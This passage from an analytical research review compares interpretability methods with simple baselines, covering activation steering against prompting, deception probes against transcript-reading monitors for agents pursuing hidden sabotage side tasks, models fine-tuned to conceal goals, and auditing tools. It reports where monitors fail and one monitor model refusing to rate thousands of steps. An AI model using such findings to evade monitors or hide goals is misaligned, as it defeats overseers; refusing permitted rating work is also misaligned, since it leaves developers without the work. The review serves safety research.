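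For the prompting baseline, Wu and colleagues had a language model write a steering prompt for each concept, then put that prompt before the user's instruction. For the steering methods, they tried 14 strengths on ten instructions per concept. They used five of the instructions to choose the best strength and reported the score on the other five.

GPT-4o mini then rated each answer 0, 1 or 2 on whether it included the concept, whether it was related to the instruction, and whether it was fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings:

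overall = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency).

*Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) uses the same scoring and includes examples. In one, a model steered towards China recommended sights in Beijing when asked for places to visit in Montgomery, Alabama. It received 2 for the concept, 1 for fluency and 0 for the instruction. The ordinary average would be 1, but the harmonic mean is 0 because the term 1/instruction grows without limit as the rating approaches 0. In another example, a model steered towards alcohol correctly translated "good evening" into French, then warned against excessive drinking. Its ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give 3 / (1/2 + 1/2 + 1) = 1.5.

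Under this rule, a method can't score well by repeating the concept without answering the question. The rule also makes low averages easier to interpret, because an answer with no zeros scores at least 1. A method that averages 0.165 therefore avoided zeros in at most 16.5% of its answers.

### Results for steering and detection

The table gives the steering scores along with AUROCs from a separate test of how well the methods detect whether a text contains a concept.

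| Method | Steering, 2B, layer 20 | Steering, 9B, layer 20 | Steering, average | Detection, average AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.731 | 1.075 | 0.894 | 0.929 |
| LoReFT | 0.722 | 0.777 | 0.741 | – |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.714 | – | 0.676 | – |
| LoRA | 0.641 | 0.602 | 0.615 | – |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.509 | 0.630 | 0.543 | 0.938 |
| Difference of means | 0.178 | 0.322 | 0.239 | 0.942 |
| SAE latent | 0.151 | 0.191 | 0.165 | 0.695 |
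| SAE latent chosen with labels | 0.132 | 0.186 | 0.157 | 0.917 |
| Linear probe | 0.091 | 0.108 | 0.098 | 0.940 |
| Supervised steering vector | 0.001 | 0.024 | 0.026 | 0.912 |

LoRA trains small matrices that modify the model's weights, and LoReFT trains small modifications to its activations. Wu and colleagues count both as fine-tuning. They ran full fine-tuning only on the smaller model, and only for 20 concepts. Their own method, ReFT-r1, trains a single vector for both detection and steering.

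Prompting had the best average, mainly because of its results on the larger model. On the smaller model, LoReFT did about as well. Difference of means and ReFT-r1 steered better than SAE latents, while linear probes, supervised steering vectors and two methods based on principal components steered worse. The claim in the paper's subtitle that even simple baselines outperform SAEs is therefore true of only some of the baselines.

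The supervised vectors may have performed poorly partly because of how Wu and colleagues tuned them. To save compute, they chose the vector methods' training settings by performance on detection, not steering. The supervised steering vector, which is trained to make the example answers more likely, almost always failed. Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, later trained a single vector with the same kind of objective and reported scores of 0.504 and 0.633 at layer 20 of the two models. The near-zero scores in AxBench are therefore weak evidence against the approach.

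The methods rank very differently on detection than on steering. Linear probes detected concepts about as well as any method but steered worse than SAE latents. Choosing the SAE latent with labelled examples raised its detection AUROC from 0.695 to 0.917 but did not improve its steering. Detection scores therefore can't replace a steering test. A method could also score well on detection here with little access to the model, since a classifier that counts words reached 0.914.

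### A partial rebuttal

The SAE in AxBench may have steered badly because its latents had poor descriptions. If a latent described as "baseball" promotes talk of statistics, using it to steer toward baseball fails even if the SAE has another latent that would work. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that poor descriptions explain at least part of the result.

Jørgensen and Hansen replaced the automatic descriptions with labels from people. They used posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums, where users tag their questions with topics such as "baseball". For each pair of latent and tag, they flagged a post as having the tag if the latent was active on more than a certain share of the post's tokens. They scored each pair with a version of F1, which combines the share of flagged posts that have the tag with the share of tagged posts that were flagged. After removing rare tags, and latents that seemed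 unlikely to affect the output, they steered Gemma 2 9B with the latents from the 50 best pairs.

On several forums, the SAE latents steered about as well as LoRA had in AxBench, but they still trailed prompting. The latents came close to prompting on the rating for including the concept, so the gap was mostly in the other two ratings. This pattern fits Jørgensen and Hansen's description of steering with latents as "controlled damage" to the model.

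They tuned their procedure on one layer and seven of the forums, and got mostly similar results on another layer and the remaining four forums. But they failed to steer Llama 3.1 8B well with the SAEs available for it.

### Which differences explain the higher scores

The two papers tested different concepts. AxBench sampled concepts at random, while Jørgensen and Hansen started with an SAE of about 131,000 latents and kept only those that best matched a tag. Their paper showed that some SAE latents steer well and that labelled data can identify them. But a user who wants to steer towards a particular concept, as in AxBench, may not find it among the 50.

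The comparison with LoRA is also uneven, because Jørgensen and Hansen copied LoRA's scores from AxBench instead of training LoRA on their own concepts. Prompting did better on their short tags than on AxBench's descriptions, and LoRA might have improved too. They also didn't use the tagged posts to train a difference-of-means or ReFT-r1 vector. Because their procedure needs labels, a vector trained on the same labels is the most informative missing baseline.

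Jørgensen and Hansen say another difference is that they chose a steering strength for each latent, while AxBench used one strength for all latents. Their description of AxBench is wrong. In the AxBench paper, Wu and colleagues state that they chose the strength separately for every concept and method, and they plot how much the best strengths varied.

The main difference is how much data each team used to choose a strength. AxBench compared 14 strengths on five answers each, so the top score could easily be due to luck. Jørgensen and Hansen compared 20 strengths on about 15 answers each and repeated the procedure with different splits of the data, which should produce better choices. But this probably explains little of the improvement, because when they tested 100 random latents with the original descriptions, the scores were close to those in AxBench. Latents that their procedure selected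 steered better than random ones even with the original descriptions, so selecting latents mattered.

*SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) had already shown that an SAE's steering results depend heavily on which latents are selected. Most latents that respond to a concept in the input don't promote it in the output. Selecting latents by an "output score", meant to predict how well they steer, nearly tripled the SAE's results on AxBench's concepts for Gemma 2 9B. The SAE then beat every other vector method at layer 31 and reached 90.7% of the best one's score at layer 20. If the best method at layer 20 was ReFT-r1, which scored 0.630, the SAE scored about 0.57, roughly half of prompting's score. Jørgensen and Hansen used the same output score, but it improved their results only modestly, perhaps because matching latents to tags had already removed most of the poor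 ones.

Both teams also relied on a language model as judge. Jørgensen and Hansen found that the judge sometimes gave a 0 for concept to answers that did reflect the concept. For example, a model steered towards Spain wrote code with a Spanish comment and received a 0. Because the scores are combined with a harmonic mean, one such mistake makes the overall score 0. A small trial with students gave no clear evidence that the judge favours particular methods.

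### Later methods that catch up with prompting

*Improved Representation Steering for Language Models* (Wu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) introduces RePS, a method that trains a steering vector on pairs of answers to the same instruction, one with the target concept and one without. Training makes the answer with the concept more likely when the vector is added, and the answer without it more likely when the vector's direction is removed.

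Heyman and Vandeputte instead trained a steering method to imitate prompting. They ran a model on the same answer with and without a steering prompt, then subtracted the activations. The prompt changed the activations strongly at some tokens and hardly at all at others, whereas most steering methods add the same vector everywhere. Their method therefore lets the strength depend on each token's activations *a*:

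a_new = a + α · max(0, a · w + b) · z.

The vector z is the steering direction, w and b determine how strongly to steer each token, and α sets the overall strength. In the most successful version, these values were trained at every layer to reproduce the activations that the prompt produces.

The table gives scores at layer 20 from Heyman and Vandeputte's paper. The paper takes its scores for prompting, RePS and HyperSteer from earlier work. HyperSteer trains a second network to produce the steering intervention from a written instruction.

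| Method | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.731 | 1.075 |
| RePS, single vector | 0.606 | 0.892 |
| RePS with LoReFT | 0.805 | 0.757 |
| HyperSteer | 0.742 | 1.091 |
| Imitation of prompting, all layers | 0.871 | 1.120 |

Steering can therefore match or slightly beat AxBench's prompting baseline, although the SAE latents in AxBench scored less than a quarter of what the baseline did. Heyman and Vandeputte's gain came from including the concept more successfully, but on the smaller model the answers became noticeably less relevant to the instruction. Their lead on the larger model is only 0.045. The baseline used a single prompt per concept, while AxBench's procedure lets steering methods choose among 14 strengths. A user who tried several prompts and kept the best might beat the baseline.

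Heyman and Vandeputte also compared the methods on three personality traits: evil, sycophancy and a tendency to hallucinate. They adjusted each method's strength until its answers were as coherent as the prompted ones, so that no method could raise its ratings at the expense of coherence. The table gives the average rating for the traits, out of 100.

| Model | Prompting | Difference of means | Imitation of prompting, all layers |
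|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 91.5 | 28.9 | 92.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 95.7 | 30.2 | 96.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 71.6 | 34.8 | 83.9 |

The lead is large only on Qwen. Heyman and Vandeputte trained their method only on prompted answers that were coherent and showed the trait, which they suggest may allow it to outperform the prompt. A fair baseline might be to generate several prompted answers and keep the best, but this would take more compute per answer.

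On a benchmark of formatting instructions, such as avoiding commas, prompting beat all the steering methods on two of four models. Gemma 2 9B followed 85.7% of the instructions when prompted and 71.9% with the best steering method. Some instructions require a specific number of sections or bullet points, which a single vector for the instruction type cannot specify. With these instructions excluded, Heyman and Vandeputte's method beat prompting on three of the four models.

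Combining prompting with steering worked best. With prompting alone, models followed between 61.8% and 85.7% of the instructions, and adding single-layer steering raised this to between 83.2% and 93.1%. Coherence fell by up to six points out of 100. A steering method that does worse than prompting can therefore still be useful alongside it, and researchers can find this out only by comparing the combination with the prompt alone.

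### Is prompting a fair baseline?

Jørgensen and Hansen write that the prompting baseline can seem unfair, because developers trained the model to follow instructions. Prompting benefits from all of that training, while the steering methods get a few dozen examples per concept. AxBench's task also suits prompting, because each concept is a short description that researchers can put directly into a prompt. Prompting's average score rose from about 0.71 on the smaller model to 1.07 on the larger one, while ReFT-r1's fell from 0.57 to 0.52. This is weak evidence of a trend, because it covers only two models and the concepts were different for each. Still, we would expect this pattern if larger models follow instructions better.

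A claim that steering is a useful way to control a model should be tested against prompting, even though prompting benefits from instruction training. Users get that benefit without extra work, so a steering method that does worse than a sentence in the prompt needs some other advantage. Jørgensen and Hansen accept that the comparison matters for most practical purposes. *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (2026) always includes prompting as a baseline because prompting is flexible and simple.

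The objection to prompting as a baseline is stronger when researchers use steering to study a model. If they want to know whether a latent labelled "baseball" promotes talk of baseball, a prompt's success is irrelevant because it doesn't test the latent. The relevant comparison is with random directions or other latents. AxBench's low scores for SAE latents count against using them to control a model, but a latent can have a consistent effect even if its description is wrong.

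### When a prompt cannot replace steering

Prompting is a poor substitute for steering when someone else can override the prompt. For example, a user might write a jailbreak that makes a model ignore a developer's instruction never to mention a topic. Wu, Yu and colleagues tested such attacks on models meant to suppress a concept. Steering with RePS withstood attacks that often defeated prompting. This is direct evidence that steering has an advantage, although the attackers could change only the text, not the activations.

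A model might also react to the instruction itself. In a safety test, telling the model that it is not being tested could make it more likely to treat the situation as a test. Anthropic avoided this problem in its experiments with Claude Sonnet 4.5 by steering against test-related vectors, but its random-latent controls don't show how an instruction would have performed. The jailbreak results don't show this either, because they involve a user overriding the instruction rather than the model reacting against it.

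Researchers could test this advantage by training a model to recognize and resist a particular instruction, then comparing prompting with steering at equal coherence. They would have to measure both the change in behaviour and how often the model mentions the intervention, because the model might also detect the steering.

Some models cannot follow written instructions. A language model without instruction training may just continue the text, and a network that analyses brain recordings has no prompt. Jørgensen and Hansen suggest using their labelling procedure on such networks. Both kinds of model can still be fine-tuned, so fine-tuning becomes the baseline that steering has to outperform.

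## Comparing detectors that read activations with methods that read text

Another simple baseline for detectors is a language model that reads the transcript and rates how suspicious it looks. A probe on a model's activations is worth having only if it catches something that a capable reader of the transcript would miss, or does the same job with less compute.

### The black-to-white boost

Parrack, Attubato and Heimersheim (2025), in *Benchmarking Deception Probes via Black-to-White Performance Boosts*, compared two monitors that look for deception. The black-box monitor reads the transcript, and the white-box monitor also receives a probe's scores for the tokens. The *black-to-white boost* is the difference between them:

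boost = AUROC(text and probe scores) − AUROC(text alone).

Existing deception probes gave only weak boosts, though Parrack and colleagues found them encouraging.

Many papers instead compare a probe alone with a text monitor alone. This tests whether the probe can replace the monitor, but it can overlook a probe that would be useful alongside one. Suppose that each has an AUROC of 0.90, that their scores follow bell curves of equal width, and that their errors are independent. Adding their scores then gives an AUROC of about 0.965. If they made exactly the same errors, adding the probe would not improve the AUROC.

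As with the invented lie detector, a strong text monitor leaves little room for a boost: at most 0.024 if its AUROC is 0.976.

Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, works out where a boost can come from. Let π be one run of a model, including its weights, input and computation, and let X(π) be the part of the run that a monitor reads. A monitor that reads x can be sure only of claims that hold in every run that would look the same to it:

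settled(x) = ⋂ {claims true of π′ : X(π′) = x}.

Reading activations as well as the transcript can therefore help a monitor only on claims that can't be settled from the transcript alone. For example, the transcript is enough to tell whether an agent's report contradicts a log shown earlier, but usually not whether the agent has a hidden goal.

This argument depends on both monitors making perfect use of what they read. Real text monitors miss things, especially in long transcripts, so a probe may outperform them even on claims that can be checked from the text alone. That can be a good reason to use the probe, but it doesn't show that the probe found information that isn't in the text.

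### Lies that the transcript reveals

Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) reported AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.999 in *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*, but the deception in their test cases was mostly visible in the transcript. For example, if a simulated trader receives an insider tip and later tells its manager that it had none, anyone who reads both messages can spot the lie. The results show that the probes work on such cases, but not that they work better than reading the transcript.

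The same problem arose in a lie-detection contest in July 2026. According to the research group EleutherAI, a black-box judge scored close to the maximum on one validation set at the start, leaving white-box methods almost no room to do better.

*Liars' Bench* (Kretschmar, Laurito and colleagues, 2025) covers a wider range of lies. The existing black-box and white-box detectors it tested systematically missed some kinds, especially when it was impossible to tell from the transcript alone whether the model had lied. White-box detectors could have an advantage when the text contains no clues, but probes can also fail in such cases.

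To separate the two situations, researchers need a definition of lying that doesn't depend on the detector. Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, look for *knowing falsehoods*, statements that the model believes to be false. They accept three kinds of evidence for what a model believes:

- The transcript contains clear evidence, such as the result of a search that the model ran.
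- The model gives a different answer when researchers remove whatever was pressuring it to lie.
- The model's training could have succeeded only if the model had learned the fact.

In the first case, the falsehood is *contextual*, and the transcript is enough to identify it. In the other two cases, it is *introspective* unless the fact is common knowledge, because the same sentence could be a lie from one model and an honest answer from another.

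### A small lead on sabotage

Hollinsworth and colleagues tested whether probes trained mostly on contextual falsehoods could compete with text monitors. Their training collection, FIBS, contains 163,016 transcripts from 28 sources. They trained four kinds of probe on activations from six layers of each model. The simplest averages linear probes over the layers, and the most complex is a small transformer that combines information from many tokens and layers. Another, called EFC, uses the activations' average over tokens and how the activations vary together.

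The tests used two benchmarks, SHADE-Arena and BashArena, in which an agent does an ordinary task and in some runs also pursues a hidden side task. After each step, the researchers added a question such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" and answered it themselves, once with "No." and once with "Yes." The difference between the probe's scores for the two answers measured how suspicious the step was. The text monitors read the agent's messages and tool calls and rated each step from 0 to 100.

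The best probes had AUROCs of 0.987 on SHADE-Arena and 0.980 on BashArena, against 0.977 and 0.976 for the best text monitors. The paper plots a 95% interval for each detector, but separate intervals are a poor guide to the probes' leads of 0.010 and 0.004 because both methods score the same episodes. An unusually hard episode can lower both AUROCs without changing the difference between them. Resampling the episodes and recalculating the difference each time would account for this. Hollinsworth and colleagues did this when they measured the benefit of more training data, and they could distinguish a gain of only 0.003 from zero.

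For BashArena, the paper also compares the EFC probe with several text monitors on the same steps. The table shows the monitor with the highest AUROC for each agent. Recall is the share of positive steps (those from the start of the side task onwards) that a detector flags at a threshold that flags at most 1% of the other steps.

| Agent | Text monitor | AUROC, monitor | AUROC, probe | Recall, monitor | Recall, probe |
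|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B | Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.976 | 0.980 | 35% | 73% |
| Nemotron-3 Ultra | Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.967 | 0.972 | 51% | 66% |
| Kimi K3 | Kimi K3 | 0.978 | 0.991 | 76% | 92% |

The probe's lead is much larger in recall than in AUROC. Recall at a low false-positive rate is closer to what a developer needs, because most of an agent's steps are harmless and someone has to check every alarm.

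Part of this gap comes from the monitors' rating scale, though. A language model asked for a number from 0 to 100 often answers 100, and no threshold can separate steps that share the top score. When Nemotron-3 Ultra monitored itself on BashArena, it gave 100 to 1.03% of the negative steps. Even a threshold of 100 therefore exceeded the 1% limit, so the monitor could not flag anything.

A less strict limit can reverse the ranking. On Nemotron-3 Ultra's SHADE-Arena episodes, the best probe caught 45.6% of positive steps at the 1% limit, and Claude Haiku 5.5 caught none. At the 5% limit, Haiku caught 88.9% and the best probe 78.9%. On Kimi K3's episodes, the monitor GPT-6.1 Sol was slightly ahead of the best probe at both the 1% limit (65.1% to 64.5%) and the 5% limit (92.0% to 89.2%). The paper's conclusion that the probes outperformed every text monitor is therefore too broad.

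### Where the comparison was uneven

The choice of follow-up question could explain the probes' lead in AUROC on two of the three BashArena agents. Hollinsworth and colleagues tried three questions. On BashArena they used a more specific one than on SHADE-Arena, asking whether the agent had taken actions towards a hidden side task, but they gave the monitors the same prompts on both benchmarks. Compared with the SHADE-Arena question, the more specific one raised the probes' AUROCs by 0.03 to 0.06 on Qwen3.5-397B and by 0.03 to 0.07 on Nemotron-3 Ultra. The EFC probe led Haiku by only 0.004 and 0.005 on these agents, so it would probably have scored lower than Haiku with the SHADE-Arena question. On Kimi K3, the more specific question raised the simplest probe's AUROC by 0.12, but the EFC probe scored at least 0.97 with all three questions.

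Another difference is that the researchers trained the probes on about 153,000 labelled transcripts and tried up to 32 combinations of training settings for each type of probe, but gave the text monitors only instructions. None of the training transcripts came from the two benchmarks, so the probes had to generalize, but a language model fine-tuned on the same transcripts would have been a closer comparison. If that model matched the probes, their advantage would come from the training data and not from the activations.

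The monitors also received less of each episode. Hollinsworth and colleagues withheld the agent's chain of thought because they expect future models to reveal less in it. This is a reasonable test for that future, but it doesn't show that probes beat the monitors developers can use today, which can read the chain of thought. The monitors didn't receive the system prompt that assigns the side task either. The paper does not describe removing this prompt before reading the agent's activations, so the activations may contain information about the instruction.

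Detecting the instruction alone would not explain the results. On Qwen3.5-397B's SHADE-Arena episodes, 11,021 of the 16,896 negative steps come from episodes with no side task, and the rest come from before the side task began. A detector that recognized only the instruction would score every positive step above those 11,021 and the same as the rest, for an AUROC of about 0.83. The probes did much better. But having the instruction in context lets the agent distinguish the actions that serve the side task from those that don't, and this may make its activations easier to classify. Researchers could test this by giving the text monitor the system prompt or by removing the prompt before they read the activations.

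Some of the strongest text monitors also refused to rate some steps. Claude Opus 5.5 refused to rate 3,434 of 21,720 steps in Qwen3.5-397B's SHADE-Arena episodes, including about half of the positive steps and 5% of the negative ones. Its AUROC falls to chance or below if refusals count as no alarm, and the refusals alone exceed the 1% limit if they count as the strongest alarm. Developers who rely on such a monitor would face the same refusals, but these results are weak evidence of how well Opus can read a transcript.

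Claude Haiku 5.5 served as a text monitor and also labelled which steps belonged to the side task. This may have helped it in the comparison, because its ratings may agree with its own labels more than another model's would.

The probes' clearest advantage is that they use less compute than the text monitors, by orders of magnitude according to Hollinsworth and colleagues. The probes reuse activations that the agent computes anyway, and add only a few tokens for the follow-up question. Since the AUROCs are nearly equal, this is a strong argument for using probes.

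### Lies that the transcript cannot reveal

To test for hidden information, researchers need cases where a text monitor cannot succeed. Hollinsworth and colleagues tried three kinds of introspective falsehood, but only one fully meets this requirement.

In one test, models answered politically sensitive questions that models developed in China often answer falsely. All four kinds of probe had AUROCs of at least 0.98 on every model except the smallest. But Claude Haiku 4.5 labeled the answers by reading them and judging whether they were false, so a text monitor that doesn't share the tested models' censorship can also solve this task. The result matters mainly to people who only have access to models with the same censorship.

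In another test, the researchers asked each model multiple-choice questions and kept those it answered the same way all ten times. They then added a hint toward either the model's own answer or a different one, and asked the model whether it would have given the same answer without the hint. The transcript doesn't show what the model believes, but a reader who knows the subject can guess, because a capable model usually believes the correct answer. A wrong answer therefore suggests that the model followed the hint.

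The cleanest test used eight versions of Qwen3.6-27B, each fine-tuned to pursue a hidden goal and deny it. The researchers asked each model about its own goal and about goals it did not have, and the probe had to distinguish false denials from honest ones. A reader who doesn't know how the model was trained cannot tell which denial is false. Seven of the models came from an earlier paper by Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026). "*Did you lie?*" evaluates lie detectors on models with verified beliefs, and it reported that probes were ineffective in this setting.

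The new probes did much better on most of the models. Their AUROC was between 0.904 and 0.997 on five of the eight, 0.81 and 0.83 on two that concealed a goal about gender, and 0.63 on one that concealed deliberate underperformance in maths. The highest score was on the one model that Hollinsworth and colleagues had trained themselves, which steered business customers towards a fictional company but behaved normally with other users. When it denied the goal to other users, the probe flagged only 2% of the denials as lies, which fits the idea that the model's beliefs depended on the role it was playing.

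Within one model, the false denials all concern a single goal and the honest ones concern others, so a probe might detect the topic rather than the dishonesty. The paper therefore also compares two models that deny the same goal, one falsely and one honestly. With the chain of thought removed, a text monitor would do no better than chance, while the probe's AUROC was 0.995. Topic can't explain this result, but the activations of two differently trained models could differ for reasons unrelated to honesty. The researchers also kept only false denials that a monitor of the chain of thought had flagged, which may have left out the harder cases.

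These results are good evidence that the activations contain information missing from the transcript. But a probe may not be the only way to get it. As a baseline, the researchers asked the model whether it had responded truthfully and calculated

self-report = log p("No") − log p("Yes").

The model may almost always answer "Yes", but "No" can still become slightly more likely after a lie. This baseline needs only the probabilities of two possible outputs, not the activations. Its median AUROC over the eight models was 0.913, compared with 0.908 for the probe. On the multiple-choice test, both scored near the maximum for Qwen models with at least 9 billion parameters, while the probe scored higher on the smallest Qwen model and on two smaller Nemotron models. A white-box detector therefore has to outperform both the output probabilities and a reader of the transcript.

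### Searching for hidden behaviours

An auditor has to discover what is wrong with a model, while someone using a lie detector already knows what to look for. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) compared auditing tools in *AuditBench*. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or inventing citations. Half of the models learned the behaviour from example conversations and half from documents that described it. They then trained each model not to confess, using one of two methods.

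Sheshadri and colleagues had an investigator, the language model Claude Haiku 4.5, question each model and then make ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. The investigator succeeded if one guess was right. They ran it 16 times per model with each tool, and it could always use ordinary chat as well. The success rate with chat alone is the baseline, and any increase over it shows what the tool adds.

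| Tools available | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Chat alone | 35.5% |
| Chat and automated text completion | 58.0% |
| Chat and automated sampling of user messages | 53.2% |
| Chat and automated prefilling | 51.6% |
| Chat and steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools are all black-box. Text completion has the model continue plain text outside the chat format, user sampling has it write the user's next message, and prefilling supplies the first words of its answer. In the automated versions, another language model writes varied inputs and returns all the results to the investigator.

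The same three techniques without automation reached only 34.5 to 35.0%, no better than chat. The investigator never used text completion in two thirds of the runs that offered it. A tool's score therefore depends heavily on how well researchers package it, and a white-box tool that fails may give useful information in a form the investigator cannot use. Sheshadri and colleagues did work on packaging the white-box tools, for example by filtering out SAE latents that looked like noise. The comparison shows which finished tools worked best with this investigator, but it cannot show which kind of access has more potential.

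White-box tools helped with one group of models, those trained on documents and given the weaker training against confession. For these models, the five white-box tools raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on average. For models trained on conversations and given the same training against confession, the rate stayed at about 34%. On models given the stronger training, which penalized confessions directly, the white-box tools did 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points worse than chat.

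An investigator can do worse with a tool than without one, even when free to ignore it, because the tool can be a distraction. For example, models steered towards honesty often falsely admitted to misbehaviour, and the investigator followed these leads.

How impressive a result looks can depend heavily on the baseline. In one example, a document-trained model with the weaker training against confession had learned to criticize proposed AI regulation. With chat alone, the investigator found this behaviour in 1 of 16 runs. Adding an SAE raised this to 8, because the investigator could use latents related to AI governance to decide what to ask about. But automated prefilling and automated text completion each succeeded in 15 runs.

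The advantage of black-box tools also depends on how the models were trained. Automated text completion found the behaviour in more than 80% of runs on models that had learned it from plain-text documents. On the hardest group of models, which were trained on conversations and strongly trained against confession, none of the 12 tools beat chat by more than 2.1 percentage points, and 9 did worse. Sheshadri and colleagues recommend testing tools on models trained in several ways, because nobody knows which kind future models will resemble.

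### Tools that describe activations in words

Some white-box tools use a second language model, a *verbalizer*, to describe the activations of the model under study. A verbalizer can give a correct and fluent answer that contains no information about the model under study, because it may recover the input text from the activations and answer using what it learned in its own training.

*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo et al., 2026) tested two such methods against an input-only baseline. Patchscopes inserts one token's activation into an untrained verbalizer. LIT trains the verbalizer to answer questions about activations and gives it the activations of every token. The test questions, such as which currency a country uses, came from earlier evaluations of these methods. In the baseline, the same language model received the input text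 and the question but no activations.

| Method | Llama 3.1 8B | Ministral 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Patchscopes | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| LIT | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Input text only | 0.64 | 0.68 |

The scores are average accuracies over six kinds of question. LIT beat the baseline on some of them, such as the Llama experiment's questions about which sport an athlete plays, but neither method beat it on average. These questions therefore cannot show that a verbalizer reveals anything about another model beyond what is in that model's input.

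The baseline leaves open whether activations contain enough of the text for a verbalizer to work this way. Li and colleagues tested this by *inverting* the activations:

1. They trained a separate model on 8.8 million passages to reconstruct a text from the activations it had caused.
2. They used this model to reconstruct the inputs of the test questions from activations at layer 15 of Llama.
3. They gave only the reconstructed text and the question to an ordinary language model.

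With the activations of all tokens, this procedure averaged 0.64 accuracy, the same as LIT. It did better than LIT on questions about where a food comes from and worse on the two kinds of question about athletes. With the activation of a single token, the reconstructions were less accurate, and the results matched Patchscopes on about half of the tasks. Reconstructing the text would therefore be enough to explain LIT's average score, though the experiment doesn't prove that LIT does this internally.

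A better test uses facts that only one of the two models knows. Li and colleagues invented people with made-up countries, foods and games, and trained the model under study on their biographies. Both verbalization methods then scored 0.00 on all six attributes. The activations may not have contained the attributes in a usable form, which weakens this result. In a simplified version with at most ten possible answers per attribute, a linear probe's accuracy was only 0.18 to 0.38.

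The reverse experiment is more convincing. The researchers trained the verbalizer, but not the model under study, on facts about the invented people, so the model's activations could not contain those facts. A faithful verbalizer should have failed, but average accuracy was 0.37 for Patchscopes and 0.27 for LIT. When both models had learned about the invented people, the averages were 0.35 and 0.24. Accuracy was no lower when the model under study lacked the knowledge, which strongly suggests that the answers came from the verbalizer.

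### Natural language autoencoders

A newer method, the *natural language autoencoder*, trains the verbalizer without questions and answers. One model describes an activation in English, and a second model tries to reconstruct the activation from the description. Training rewards both models for an accurate reconstruction, so a description with some false details can still earn a high reward if the reconstruction is close to the original.

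Denamganaï measured how much the reconstruction depends on such details in one released autoencoder for Qwen2.5-7B. The test compares two descriptions c of the same activation h by the score

score(c) = cos(R(c), h),

where R(c) is the activation that the second model reconstructs from c. Over 40 conversations, the autoencoder's own description always scored higher than descriptions of activations from eight other conversations, in 320 of 320 comparisons.

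Another language model then changed a single claim in each description, for example by replacing "trademark" with "copyright". The original description scored better than the altered version in only 60.2% of comparisons, with a 95% interval of 47.1% to 72.8% based on 35 conversations, which includes chance. The score responded more to wording than to whether the claims were true. Changing one claim increased the angle between the reconstruction and the real activation by only 0.06 degrees on average, while lightly rewording the description without changing its meaning increased it by 1.78 degrees.

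The original did slightly better against the altered versions than against a control in which Denamganaï swapped single words mechanically, without trying to make a claim false. The original won 48 to 51% of comparisons with this control in six versions of the test. The reconstruction may therefore carry a weak signal about truth, but the sample is too small to be sure. A judge confirmed that the meaning had changed in only 48% of the attempts to alter one claim, so many conversations had fewer than eight altered versions.

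A human monitor could score above 60.2%, although Denamganaï treats that figure as an upper limit because the scoring method uses the real activation, which a human never sees. The "true" description in each comparison is the autoencoder's own text, so a person who had read that text would choose the identical one. The result also depends on the autoencoder's description being true to begin with. The experiment is good evidence that training does little to penalize a small false detail, but it doesn't measure how often descriptions contain false details or how well people notice them.

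The perfect identification score should also be compared with an input-only baseline. A short summary of each conversation would probably be enough to distinguish it from eight others. The altered claims were false because the conversation did not support them, so a model that read the conversation could in principle catch them all. Denamganaï did not run this control and calls it the natural next step.

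Researchers can also design the task so that the input text doesn't reveal the answer. Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (*Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, 2026) gave the same input to an original model and a fine-tuned version of it, subtracted one set of activations from the other, and had the autoencoder describe the difference. Because both models read the same text, the text cannot explain how they differ. The most informative tokens came before the user's prompt, so the fine-tuned model didn't have to write anything.

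In most of the models tested, this method let the autoencoders recover the secret word that the model had learned to conceal. The autoencoders also beat a black-box baseline at detecting emergent misalignment, in which narrow fine-tuning makes a model misbehave more broadly, but they did worse than the best existing methods for comparing two models. Those methods also use the models' internals, so the remaining question is whether the autoencoders' descriptions in words are useful enough to justify their lower accuracy.

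## Comparing unlearning and model editing with fine-tuning and prompting

Prompting and fine-tuning are also baselines for methods that change the information stored in a model. *Unlearning* tries to make a model behave as if it had never been trained on some data, such as a patient's records or facts that could help someone build a biological weapon. *Model editing* changes one stored fact, for example so that a model names a country's new president instead of the old one. Both should leave the rest of the model's behavior unchanged, so researchers have to measure side effects as well as success.

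| Reference | Use in unlearning | Use in editing |
|---|---|---|
| Untouched model | How much there was to forget, and how much ability to preserve | How often the model already gave the new answer, and what else it got right |
| Retrained model | How a model behaves if it never saw the data | How a model behaves if it learned the new fact from the start |
| Plain fine-tuning | Whether a specialized training objective adds anything | Whether a specialized change to the weights adds anything |
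| Prompt or filter | Whether the behaviour requires new weights | The same |

Retraining a large model after every deletion request would take too much compute, but a benchmark can make retraining practical. TOFU, a popular unlearning benchmark, uses fine-tuning to teach a model 4,000 questions and answers about 200 invented authors. Researchers can then fine-tune a second copy of the original model on the same data, leaving out the authors that the first copy has to forget. They have no such copy for WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions on hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, because models pick up this knowledge during their general training. The usual target for WMDP is 25% accuracy, the expected score from guessing among four options.

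### Prompts and filters as unlearning baselines

In *Guardrail Baselines for Unlearning in LLMs*, Thaker, Maurya and colleagues (2024) tested how far a model can appear to unlearn without changing its weights. They told Llama 2 7B to answer as if it had never known the Harry Potter books. This halved its familiarity score on 300 questions about the books, but 20 steps of fine-tuning lowered it more. The instruction also reduced accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, from 57.7% to 18.9%. That is below the 25% expected from guessing, so the instruction probably disrupted how the model answered.

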